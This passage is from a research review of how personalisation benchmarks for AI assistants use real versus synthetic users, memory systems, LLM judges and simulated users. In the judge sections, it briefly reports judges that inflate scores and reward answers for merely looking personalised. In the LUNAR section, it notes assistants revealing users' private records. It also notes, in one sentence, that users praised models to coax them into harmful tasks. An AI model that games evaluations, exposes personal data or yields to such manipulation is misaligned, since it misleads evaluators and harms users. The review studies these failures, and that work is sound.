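| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 83.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.9 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.8 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.9 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with A-Mem | 29.0 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with EverMemOS | 72.5 | 16.7 |

All seven memory systems were worse than GPT-4.1-mini alone at distinguishing role-play from fact. EverMemOS greatly improved the use of true facts, but the other six systems reduced it. A system that stores "is a student" without noting that the user was role-playing will later present it as a fact.

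A model can also pass the role-play test by ignoring the user. This may be how Llama 4 Maverick came second on it despite scoring lowest of the language models on using true facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did reasonably well on both, so the two aims don't have to conflict.

The memory systems did find more of the information. EverMemOS found 93% of the memories in the answer key, compared with 36% for GPT-4.1-mini alone. But only 5% of what EverMemOS stored matched the key. Some of the rest may have been true facts that the key left out, but an assistant would still have to sort through about 20 entries for each one the annotators considered worth keeping.

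Mem0 had the best balance, with an F1 of 0.457 against 0.297 for GPT-4.1-mini alone. However, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.537 in the main extraction results, higher than any memory system. The two experiments evidently differed, so it isn't clear that memory systems improve extraction overall.

### WildChat compared with LoCoMo

Xiao and colleagues argue that synthetic conversations are less varied than real ones and state preferences too openly. To show this, they compare WildChat with LoCoMo, a synthetic dataset from 2024 used to test long-term memory.

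| Measure | LoCoMo | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| "Sentences" | 5,882 | 5,882 |
| Tokens | 133,438 | 264,754 |
| Vocabulary | 5,556 | 22,300 |
| Average tokens per "sentence" | 23 | 45 |
| Median tokens per "sentence" | 20 | 13 |

WildChat's vocabulary is four times as large, but the sample has only twice as many tokens. Vocabulary normally grows more slowly than the number of words, so the extra text can't fully explain the difference.

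But the two datasets contain different kinds of conversation. Two language-model agents with assigned personas wrote each LoCoMo dialogue, and people checked it for consistency, according to *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026). The agents play two people chatting about their lives, a casual style that *RecMem* (2026) contrasts with ordinary exchanges between a user and an assistant. Even in real conversations, someone telling a friend about their weekend will use different words from someone asking a chatbot to fix a program.

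The number of speakers probably differs greatly too. *AMA* (2026) reports that LoCoMo has ten conversations, averaging 27.2 sessions of 21.6 turns each. That makes about 5,875 turns, almost exactly the number of "sentences" in the comparison, so the "sentences" are probably whole messages and the LoCoMo sample is probably the entire dataset, with at most 20 speakers. A WildChat sample of the same size could come from thousands of people, and it would contain more different words even if each person's vocabulary were just as narrow.

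The median WildChat message is shorter than the median LoCoMo message, but WildChat's mean message length is nearly twice LoCoMo's, so a few WildChat messages must be very long. These may contain pasted documents or code, which would add many unusual words without making the conversation itself more varied.

None of these measures shows how people express preferences. Xiao and colleagues illustrate that with a few examples, such as a synthetic speaker who is a fan of science fiction and a real user who asks where to buy science fiction novels in Los Angeles. The contrast is plausible, but the real user might have been looking for a present, so the question may not reflect their own taste.

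A fairer comparison would match messages from simulated users of an assistant, as in PersonaMem or PERMA, with WildChat messages on the same topics, in the same language and from the same number of people. Annotators could then count how often each group openly states a preference. Until someone does this, the comparison with LoCoMo shows only that one synthetic dataset differs from WildChat, not that synthetic users in general are unrealistic.

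### Turning reactions into preference data

AlpsBench does not show whether users liked the answers they got. Users' reactions sometimes show this, and researchers have tried to learn from them for years. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used signs such as whether the user replied and how long the reply was, which it describes as coarse proxies for quality.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, used what people wrote. They gave GPT-4o nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision, and had it search 148,715 WildChat conversations. It found signs of one or the other in 12.8% of them. They then turned the reactions into pairs of answers:

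1. They took the conversation up to the answer that the user complained about, and used that answer as the rejected one.
2. GPT-4o summarised what the user seemed to want, such as concise and direct answers.
3. GPT-4o wrote a new answer that followed the summary, and this became the preferred one.

In another version, the smaller models that the researchers were training wrote both answers. The resulting dataset has 20,281 examples.

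In the main version, the user did complain about the rejected answer but never saw the preferred one. If Ana reads a long comparison of suppliers and replies "so which one?", GPT-4o might infer that she wants a clear recommendation and write a two-line answer as the preferred one. Ana might have liked it, or she might have wanted the same comparison with a recommendation at the end.

Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the two answers in 500 pairs. Without the summary, GPT-4o didn't reliably favour the answer that followed it. Given the summary as a checklist, it favoured that answer in over 70% of the pairs where it had written the preferred answer itself. The new answers therefore usually followed the summaries, but GPT-4o wrote the summaries and the answers and also judged them, so an error in a summary would go unnoticed.

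Training on the data improved small models on three general benchmarks. For example, Phi 3's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions, rose from 15.4% to 32.4%. These gains are evidence of better answers in general, not of personalisation. Shi and colleagues say they want to capture most people's preferences rather than any individual's. For their test set, they grouped similar requests and kept those with the most typical preferences, which removes the unusual tastes that a personalisation benchmark needs.

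### What a reaction reveals

A complaint shows that a particular answer didn't satisfy a particular user, and it often shows what was missing. This is better evidence than a language model's guess about what a user with a certain profile would like. But many complaints are about problems that would bother anyone, such as a wrong date, so they don't reveal a personal preference. Users in WildFeedback were most often dissatisfied because the answer needed revising or contained factual errors, and less often because of its style.

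The number of user reactions researchers find depends on what they count as a reaction. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled conversations by hand, using a broader definition of feedback that included rewordings of the request and requests for missing information. They found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of 34 WildChat conversations, and almost all of it was negative. GPT-4o-mini, which they used to find feedback automatically, detected only about 36% of the messages they had labelled as feedback.

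Praise is both rare and hard to interpret. In LMSYS, a set of conversations from Chatbot Arena, Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks. A system that learned to repeat whatever users praised would learn from these cases too.

They also tested whether the content of a complaint helps a stronger model write a better answer. On LMSYS, answers written with the complaint showed no advantage over fresh ones. A reward model scored them higher in 48% of cases when it was given the complaint, and in 19% when it wasn't. Training on answers written with the complaint helped with short questions written by researchers but not with longer ones from real users.

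A reaction also doesn't show how widely a preference applies. Ana's "So which one?" applies to one question on one day, and the log may not record that she was at the office. If GPT-4o summarises it as "prefers concise answers", the preference tag has no condition or date.

### From disliked answers to UXBench Pro

*UXBench Pro*, published in October 2026 by researchers including Tencent's Yuanbao team, has 1,000 test cases from the logs of a mainstream Chinese assistant. The users had agreed to let their conversations be used for research. The researchers started with 71,221 sessions in which the user had given explicit negative feedback. Several AI agents then debated whether each complaint reflected a real failure, and 58.5% of the sessions were kept. The researchers balanced the final set across 12 kinds of task.

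Because the cases start from answers that users disliked, they are difficult but don't represent how the assistant performs in ordinary use. The most common faults were excessive length, misunderstanding what the user wanted and leaving the task incomplete, which together accounted for 63.8% of cases, while factual errors accounted for only 6.8%. When seven newer assistants answered the same requests, a trained judge found their answers satisfactory in 54.8% of cases that had involved a factual error, but only 32.8% of those where the original answer had been too long.

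A language model rewrote every query in full to protect users' privacy. The rewrites keep each user's purpose but may lose clues to their preferences, such as how polite the original message was and how carefully it was typed.

Each case comes with a profile made up of seven broad categories:

- how the user gives feedback
- age group
- spending power, mostly judged by the price of their phone
- how heavily they use AI
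- role, such as student or parent
- type of region
- level of education.

The system derives these tags from real data, but none of them is a preference about answers. Ana's profile would describe a well-educated, working-age adult in a big city. It would be the same at home and at the office, and before and after she changed jobs. Some of the tags are rough even as descriptions. For about 20% of users, the price of their phone does not match the platform's own label for their wealth. UXBench Pro therefore reduces each user to a few tags that are coarser than those in PrefEval.

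### When the profile helped

Seven assistants each answered the 1,000 requests twice, once with the user's profile and once without. A reward model trained to predict which of two answers a given user would prefer then compared the answers. No user saw them. The reward model chose the answer written with the profile in 45.2% of comparisons when it was also given the profile, and in 37.5% when it wasn't.

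The average hides large differences between users who give feedback in different ways.

| Feedback habit | Definition | Answer with profile preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive | Frequent and mixed | 62.8% |
| Critical | Mostly negative | 61.3% |
| Lenient | Mostly positive | 43.9% |
| Silent | None or almost none | 39.5% |
| Light | Occasional | 38.1% |

Silent and light users make up 65.6% of the sample, so they lower the average. Weighting each group equally gives a nearly even result (49.9%). But these results are a model's predictions about each group, and there is the least evidence about what silent users like because they rarely give feedback. The profile given to the judge also includes the user's feedback habit, so some of the differences could come from the model's associations with a word like "critical".

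The assistants may also have used the profiles badly. All except GPT-5.5 tended to write shorter answers with a profile, and the more they shortened them, the less the judge favoured them (a correlation of 0.96 across the seven assistants). Only GPT-5.5's answers with a profile won in every group. The 45.2% figure therefore reflects both how useful the information was and how these assistants responded to it.

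Profiles helped more early in a conversation. The judge preferred the answer with the profile in 50.2% of cases with no earlier conversation, but in only 39.6% of cases with four or more earlier turns. Once a user has asked several questions, a broad description of them probably adds little.

### How well the judge and the simulator match people

The researchers built two further benchmarks to check their own tools. URM-Bench tests whether a judge can predict a real user's choice between two answers. Its 800 pairs come from occasions when users had an answer regenerated or chose between two answers. Without the profile, the trained reward model was right 76.9% of the time, while language models that lacked this training scored 55–65%. With the profile, the reward model was right 81.9% of the time.

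Profiles helped mainly on the 200 pairs of answers that differed in style. All 19 judges became more accurate on those pairs, by an average of 10.7 points. Profiles made almost no difference when judging which answer recognised the user's current state or underlying need. Reversing all seven categories shifted the reward model's accuracy on style by 17.4 points. Changing only the user's expertise shifted it by 11.0 points, while changing the region had almost no effect.

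Ten human annotators also chose between the two answers, seeing the conversation but not the user's profile. They matched the user's choice 82.7% of the time overall and 80.7% on style. This suggests that most of the pairs contain an answer that most people would prefer. URM-Bench is therefore a good test of whether a judge recognises a better answer, but a weaker test of whether it understands an individual user.

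The reward model's training data also rest on the assumption that users prefer a regenerated answer to the original. This must often be true, but some users will have regenerated an answer out of curiosity or settled for the new one because they were tired of trying.

After each answer, UXBench Pro's simulated user writes the next message, rates its experience from 1 to 5 on four measures (such as progress towards its goal), and decides whether to leave. To make the simulated user sound realistic, the system searches 135,915 real follow-up messages and shows it three that users wrote in similar situations.

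USimBench compares simulated users with what real users did next in 150 sessions. Giving the models real examples made their simulated messages closer in meaning to real users' messages for 11 of 12 models. But it improved predictions of feedback, such as when a user would click "dislike", on all three measures for only three of the ten models with complete results, and the average got slightly worse. Researchers who check only whether simulated users sound like people could easily miss this weakness in predicting feedback.

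The simulator's ratings of its own experience are even less certain. With one set of instructions, Hunyuan-3's four ratings never changed during 82% of its longer conversations, whatever the assistant said. More detailed instructions seemed to reduce the problem, but the researchers tested them on different models. They also note that agreement between the simulator's ratings and its behaviour doesn't show that real users feel the same way.

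### LUNAR's generated behaviour

People also reveal preferences through what they book and buy. For *LUNAR*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) created 12 weeks of app activity for each of 150 users, covering clothing, food, housing and travel. There are 143,008 records, or about 11 a day for each user. The benchmark has 300 requests, such as a question about train tickets, and 188 need evidence from more than one area.

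All the released data is synthetic. The researchers used anonymised records from a large commercial platform only as a guide. A language model expanded a real person's demographic details into a profile, planned each week, day and time slot, and then wrote the individual records. At each stage the researchers gave it real statistics or events, which they removed at the end.

Using real records as a guide made the synthetic ones more lifelike. Zhang and colleagues measured this with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For spending amounts, the divergence from real users was 0.105 with the real records and 0.330 without them, compared with 0.037 between two groups of real users. For the timing of activities, LUNAR's users were about as close to real users as two groups of real users were to each other.

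As with PersonalLLM's simulated users, a match between whole populations doesn't show that any one user is realistic. LUNAR also keeps each user's profile fixed for all 12 weeks, so it can't test whether a model detects a change in preferences.

To write the scoring guide, a language model first answers each request without any information about the user. It then identifies personal information that could improve the answer, and the system finds or creates matching records. GPT-5.1 scores the final answers from 1 to 5 for coverage and depth. A generic answer gets 2, and an answer that mentions the user's data but gives advice that would suit anyone gets 3.

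In the researchers' example, a user asks for boarding advice two hours before a flight. According to the records, they have just bought sunscreen spray at the airport and spent the night in a children's themed room. The top-scoring answer warns about liquids in hand luggage and gives tips for travelling with children. This could be very helpful, but the user might not be travelling with children, as the room could have been the last one available.

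The table gives average scores for two of the 19 models.

| Information supplied | Gemini Flash | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 2.27 |
| Full history | 3.90 | 3.83 |
| Relevant records only | 4.02 | 4.07 |
| Records found by search | 3.13 | 3.15 |
| Mem0 summaries | 2.90 | 2.97 |

For all 19 models, searching the original records worked better than searching Mem0's summaries, by 0.21 points on average. A summary such as "often travels by air" loses the details that matter in the boarding example. Larger models weren't always better. With the full history, Qwen3-32B scored 2.42, below the 2.60 of the smaller Qwen3-14B.

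On requests that needed evidence from several areas, Kimi-K2.6 scored 4.14 with all the relevant evidence and 3.11 with evidence from only one area. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the scoring guide gives credit for using evidence that the model no longer had.

The same scoring can reward answers that users would find intrusive. The top-scoring answer in the boarding example tells the user what they bought that morning, where and when. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.1 score privacy separately, and models with higher personalisation scores tended to score lower on privacy. Kimi-K2.6 did reasonably well on both, while Gemini Flash revealed too much. Three annotators checked 40 answers, and their rankings agreed with GPT-5.1's in 76.6% of cases for personalisation and 71.1% for privacy. The users are fictional, so the annotators' judgements can't show what they would have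 welcomed.

### Which parts are real

The table separates what came from users from what a model wrote, and shows what decides whether an answer is right.

| Benchmark | From real users | Written or rewritten by a model | Standard for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpsBench | Conversations | Draft memories, new requests, later conversations with changes, reference answers | Memories and answers that annotators checked |
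| WildFeedback | Conversations and reactions | Summaries of preferences, preferred answers | GPT-4o's comparison, with or without the summary |
| UXBench Pro | Dislikes, and the data behind the profiles | Queries, new answers, simulated users' messages | A trained reward model and a simulated user |
| URM-Bench | Choices between two answers | Queries | The user's choice |
| USimBench | What users did next | Queries, simulated messages | The user's next messages and feedback |
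| LUNAR | Nothing in the released data | Profiles, records, requests, scoring guides | GPT-5.1, using the scoring guide |

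## Where synthetic users and automated judges differ from people

Researchers can find out how much the synthetic parts of a benchmark matter by running the same test with real and synthetic material and comparing the results. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) does this for three steps that a personalised assistant must carry out: extracting facts about the user from past conversations, deciding which of them matter for a new request, and using those to write an answer. Three annotators judged the results of each step.

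### Extracting facts about the user

The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, extract "attributes" from the conversations of 47 WildChat users and 30 invented users, ten each from CUPID, PrefEval and PersonaLens. They define an attribute as a stable statement about the user that doesn't depend on the situation, such as that the user prefers bullet points or programs in Java. Annotators marked each of the 1,983 attributes as making sense, possibly making sense or not making sense. They questioned an additional 22% of attributes when the conversations came from real users.

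GPT-5.4 then sorted 1,225 questioned attributes by type of problem. In 53.9%, the extractor had overgeneralised, for example by concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French. Another 20.3% lacked evidence. In 16.1%, the extractor had confused the content of a task with facts about the user, as when it read a fictional cover letter and recorded that the user had five years of marketing experience. These percentages cover both real conversations and the synthetic datasets, which supplied about 29% of the questioned attributes.

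Synthetic conversations are easier partly because their designers wrote them to reveal something about the user. People mostly write to a chatbot to get something done, and they reveal things about themselves incidentally.

A small classifier trained on the annotators' labels caught 93% of the problematic attributes, and 59% of the attributes it flagged were problematic. In a trial with 250 attributes, the extractor revised whatever the classifier flagged, and the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. Vaguer wording may explain some of this gain. "May be interested in French" is easier to accept than "is learning French", but it's less useful to an assistant.

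### Whether real users are more varied

The same study measured how much users' attributes differed in meaning. The average distance between WildChat users was 0.656, about the same as between CUPID's invented users (0.649) and less than in PrefEval (0.689) and PersonaLens (0.706). Many WildChat users had used the chatbot only briefly or only for programming.

Zhang and colleagues then selected 5,000 of the more active WildChat users for variety, which raised the distance to 0.737. This shows that a large log contains enough varied users to build a diverse test, but not that real users are generally more varied than synthetic ones, because the researchers didn't select the synthetic users for variety. Extraction errors can also inflate the measure. If the extractor wrongly records one programmer as a marketing expert and another as a student of French, the two will look more different than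 they are.

### Choosing which facts matter

For the second step, the researchers paired each of 41 requests with the attributes of four WildChat users, which gave almost 4,000 combinations. The annotators and five models decided whether each attribute should affect the answer at all. Each annotator said yes for about 20% of the attributes, while the models said yes for 40–60%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best balance of precision and recall among the five models. Its results imply that it selected about 40 of every 100 attributes, and that a majority of the annotators considered only 15 of those 40 relevant. It missed about three others that a majority considered relevant.

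One request was for the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, predicted that the answer should take the user's creativity into account. After training on the annotators' judgements, it predicted that a basic definition should stay the same. This training raised its precision from 27% to 61%. A classifier trained on the same judgements did almost as well, though its test set covered only five requests.

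The five models agreed with one another more than the annotators did, with an average Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement) of 0.60 compared with 0.43. Agreement between models and annotators was lower still, at 0.30. Agreement between two LLM judges is therefore weak evidence that either is right, because both may make the same mistakes.

### Whether personalised answers are better

In the third step, each model wrote a generic answer and a personalised one. For the personalised answer, it received only attributes that most annotators had judged relevant, so errors in the first two steps couldn't affect it. Annotators then rated the pair from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one).

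They judged 54.6% of the personalised answers equal to or worse than the generic ones, but the average rating was 3.18, so personalisation helped slightly overall. It slightly improved answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made those from Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B slightly worse.

The same five models also acted as judges:

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with people's ratings |
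|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

All five judges rated the personalised answers higher than people did, but Llama-3.3-70B, which gave the highest ratings, also had the highest correlation with people's ratings. A judge can therefore rate answers far too highly and still be relatively good at predicting which ones people will prefer.

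The correlations are low, but the three annotators' ratings also had an average correlation of only 0.325 with one another. The ratings of a fourth person who agreed with each of them to the same extent would correlate with their average at only about 0.44. By this standard, the best automated judges did somewhat worse than another person would, and the worst did much worse.

Some judges reward answers for looking personalised. Several of the open models gave higher ratings to answers that named an attribute of the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning". People rated such answers almost the same as others (a difference of 0.03 points), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower. Models that named attributes more often in their own answers tended to reward this more as judges (a correlation of 0.90, based on only five models).

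### Judging on someone else's behalf

The annotators in this study were guessing what other people would want, so a WildChat user might have welcomed an answer that all three annotators found intrusive. Agreement between the annotators was moderate at best in each of the three steps (kappas of 0.31 to 0.43), and all the conversations were in English.

The study also leaves out preferences that depend on context or change over time. Its definition of an attribute would exclude Ana's wish for short answers at the office, because that wish depends on the situation. Zhang and colleagues leave updating outdated memories to future work.

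In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) had people assess the results produced for them, which avoided the problem of judging for others. Their tool reads papers a researcher has chosen, writes a profile of the researcher, suggests ways to tailor a report, and then writes the report. It first did well in a conventional test with synthetic users and LLM judges. For example, judges shown a user's profile picked the personalised suggestions over generic ones 91–95% of the time. In a small early study, five real users liked the personalised and generic suggestions about equally.

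The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each as they used the tool. The participants were satisfied with 73% of its output. Their complaints about the rest revealed nine common problems that the original measures had missed. Some profiles applied a detail from a few papers to all of the scientist's work, which resembles the overgeneralisation in WildChat. Some suggestions were so narrow that they would have left out useful material.

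Balepur and colleagues next told four LLM judges what each problem was and asked them to predict whether a participant had been satisfied. Participants liked the output in two-thirds of the test cases, so a judge that always predicted satisfaction would score about 67%. None of the four did significantly better than this. Adding more examples to the instructions made little difference, though the researchers say training a judge on more data might help.

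Other studies report much closer agreement between judges and people. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), an LLM judge matched the majority choice of human annotators in 90% of cases (a kappa of 0.80), based on 419 individual human judgements. The annotators were graduate students who saw the same profile as the judge and chose the answer that was more personalised and useful. Guo and colleagues also found that their judge's scores correlated with people's when both used the same scoring guide. These checks show that a model can apply a description of a user much as another reader would, but they don't test whether the user would agree with the description or like the answer.

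Judges may agree less often when the request itself is personal. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) had people and models compare answers to ordinary prompts and to versions of those prompts rewritten for a particular user. Agreement between people fell from 94% on the ordinary prompts to 40% on the personalised ones, and agreement between people and models fell from 90% to 50%. The personalised sample was very small. The models still agreed with one another every time, which is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen cases where the models agreed.

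An LLM judge can also give a convincing explanation for a wrong verdict. *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026) found that judges could argue fluently for or against recommending the same item to the same user. For example, a judge could recommend another crime novel because the user has read ten, or reject it because the user needs a change. Training the judge on what users engaged with made it as accurate as an existing production system. UXBench Pro's reward model, which learned from users' choices, also outperformed untrained judges.

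### How simulated users behave

A simulated user needs to behave like a person as well as have plausible preferences. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested 24 simulators against 10,000 WildChat conversations, half about coding and half about writing:

1. GPT-4o wrote a short description of what the real user was trying to achieve.
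2. The simulator received this goal and held its own conversation with an assistant.
3. Another model described how the real and simulated users behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers.
4. The researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group.

They summarised the difference as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which LUNAR's designers also used. As a baseline without simulation, they compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals.

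| Users compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mixed | 0.226 | 0.459 |

In coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro did well at rejecting solutions and asking for alternatives. It rarely wrote the terse, businesslike messages that real users often send, and it added thanks, greetings and enthusiasm that they usually leave out.

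Randomly choosing one of two simulators for each conversation reduced the gap when the two behaved differently, but most of the gap remained. Many simulators made similar mistakes, so getting the same result with several of them doesn't show that it would hold for people.

Some of the gap may have other causes. The real users were talking to older ChatGPT models, while the simulated users were talking to Qwen3.5-122B, and people adapt to the assistant they're using. The short goals also left out background that the real users had. Mehri and colleagues didn't measure how the gap affects an assistant's score, or test whether a simulated user would prefer the same answers as the real one.

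### Training a model to act as a user

Most user simulators are assistant models told to play a user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserLM-8b, which was instead trained on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to predict the user's next message from a general goal and the conversation so far. It also learned when to end the conversation.

On a measure of how varied opening messages were, UserLM-8b, a model trained to write as the user, scored 94.6%, compared with 94.0% for real people in PRISM and 74.4% for GPT-4o playing a user. A program that detects AI-written text gave UserLM-8b's messages an average 80% chance of being human, compared with 90% for people's and 3% for GPT-4o's. UserLM-8b was also much better than GPT-4o at ending conversations when the real user had. Training worked better when it started from a model that hadn't already learned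 to be an assistant.

UserLM-8b was trained on WildChat, which overlaps with the data in the test by Mehri and colleagues and may partly explain its good result on writing there. It did worse on a different kind of task in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), where 451 people and 31 simulators played customers of an airline or a shop, with detailed instructions about what they wanted. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 out of 100 on an index of resemblance to people, compared with 76.0 for the best simulator and 92.7 for groups of people compared with one another. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

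Instructions alone may not fix a simulator either. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a new prompt based on how its behaviour had differed from people's. Some features of its messages became more lifelike, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### How simulated users affect an assistant's score

Zhou and colleagues tested the same assistant on the same tasks to see how replacing people with simulated customers changed its score. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people and more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Simulated customers tended to give information early and stay polite, which made the assistant's job easier. For example, 49% of GPT-4o's messages contained polite wording, compared with 15% of people's.

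The four models trained to imitate users or human-like speech all produced scores below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to difficulty following the instructions rather than to greater realism. The same problem could affect the best-known result from Naous and colleagues, in which GPT-4o's score as an assistant on maths and coding tasks fell from 74.6% with a GPT-4o user to 57.4% with UserLM-8b. UserLM-8b conveyed somewhat less of the necessary information and often added its own requirements. No people did these tasks, so the study can't show which score is closer to the one GPT-4o would get with real users.

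In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated customers could underestimate or overestimate GPT-4o's success with real people, depending on the task. They chose 18 shopping tasks based on how often GPT-4o had succeeded with a simulated customer in five attempts. GPT-4o succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

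Some of this pattern is probably due to chance in how the researchers chose the tasks. An assistant that succeeds on a task 20% of the time has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing it five times in a row. After five failures, its score would tend to rise in a new set of attempts even with the same simulated customer. A second set of simulated attempts would show how much of the difference came from using real people.

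The simulated results were also less accurate for some groups. In the US, the average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A benchmark with one kind of simulated user could therefore hide that an assistant works less well for some people.

### The same questions from 800 real accounts

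Most benchmarks send a question to a model with no information about who is asking. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, compared answers produced this way with the answers people get in their own accounts. They had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste in 13 prompts and report the answers. They also sent the same prompts to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash without any user history.

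Answers to the nine requests for recommendations varied more in people's accounts than when the model had no user history. When asked for five companies, the model without history included Tesla 93% of the time, but only 35% of real accounts received it. The figures for Patagonia were 91% and 37%. Adding an invented user profile also made the answers more varied, sometimes more than in real accounts.

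Personalisation is a likely cause of the greater variety, but the chat services may differ from direct access to the model in other ways, such as hidden instructions. Asking the same questions through new accounts with no history would help separate these effects. Participants weren't asked whether the recommendations suited them, so the variety doesn't show that personalisation worked.

Two of the other prompts came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. One produced all four answers in people's accounts, even though the correct answer doesn't depend on the user. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which the models' answers already varied, so this result is weak evidence of how often personalisation causes such errors.

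The researchers then gave the models 514 MMLU questions along with the histories or profiles of ten simulated users. Scores varied by about as much as the 3.7-point gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard, and Gemini 2.0 Flash always scored lower with this information than without it. The researchers conclude that personalisation could completely reorder such a leaderboard. However, they tested only two models and used simulated users for this part, and the order wouldn't change if personal information lowered every model's score by the same amount.

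### When errors change a ranking

An error changes the ranking only if it affects some assistants more than others. Suppose people give assistant A's answers an average of 3.3 and assistant B's 3.2. An LLM judge agrees with them except that it adds half a point whenever an answer names one of the user's interests. A names one in 10% of its answers and B in 60%. The judge then gives A an average of 3.35 and B 3.50, so it ranks the worse assistant first.

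The judges' differing reactions to named attributes make this plausible, but Zhang and colleagues don't report whether it changed the order of the five models. The table shows which effects researchers have measured against real people.

| Replacement | Effect on scores | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic conversations for extracting facts | Higher | Not reported |
| LLM judges of personalised answers | Higher | Not reported |
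| Simulated customers | Usually higher, but possibly lower on the hardest tasks | Not reported |
| Simulated students and writers | Not the focus of the comparison | Partly preserved |
| Questions without user history | Less varied recommendations, with no measured effect on a full benchmark score | Tested only with simulated users |

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with one of nine assistants on a maths problem or a document, then repeated the conversations with simulated users. When results were grouped by assistant and by difficulty or document type, ratings based on the simulated conversations had a correlation of 0.61 with people's ratings for maths and 0.55 for documents. The correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator received a detailed profile of the person's knowledge, preferences and writing style.

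This is the best evidence here that simulation can preserve much of a ranking, but it probably overstates how well simulation would work for new users, because GPT-4o wrote each profile from the same conversation that the simulator then tried to reproduce. In the document task, people rated all the assistants about the same except two weak ones, so a simulator could get a high correlation mainly by identifying those two.

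An average ranking may not suit an individual user. When two people discussed the same topic with the same assistant, their conversation ratings differed by more than one point out of ten in 41.9% of cases.

### The case for simulation

Simulation is cheap and easy to repeat. Dou and colleagues spent about $10,000 on their human conversations, and estimate that simulated evaluation costs less than 3% as much as human evaluation. They also note that it's hard to recruit a comparable group of people for each new assistant, whereas researchers can run the same simulated users again.

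Simulating users also lets researchers isolate causes. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. In HorizonBench, Li and colleagues could add one sentence about a changed preference and leave everything else the same.

Synthetic users also protect privacy, because researchers can publish an invented user's entire history, including illnesses and debts, without exposing anyone. Researchers lose some of this protection if they make the simulator more realistic by giving it a profile drawn from a real person's conversations.

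Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare many assistants, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and level of difficulty. Researchers would report whether the ranking and main conclusions stayed the same. For personalisation, these people would also need to use their own histories and judge the answers they receive. Such testing is still rare. Balepur and colleagues found that only two of 31 papers on personalisation at ACL 2025, a major language-technology conference, included a study with real end users.
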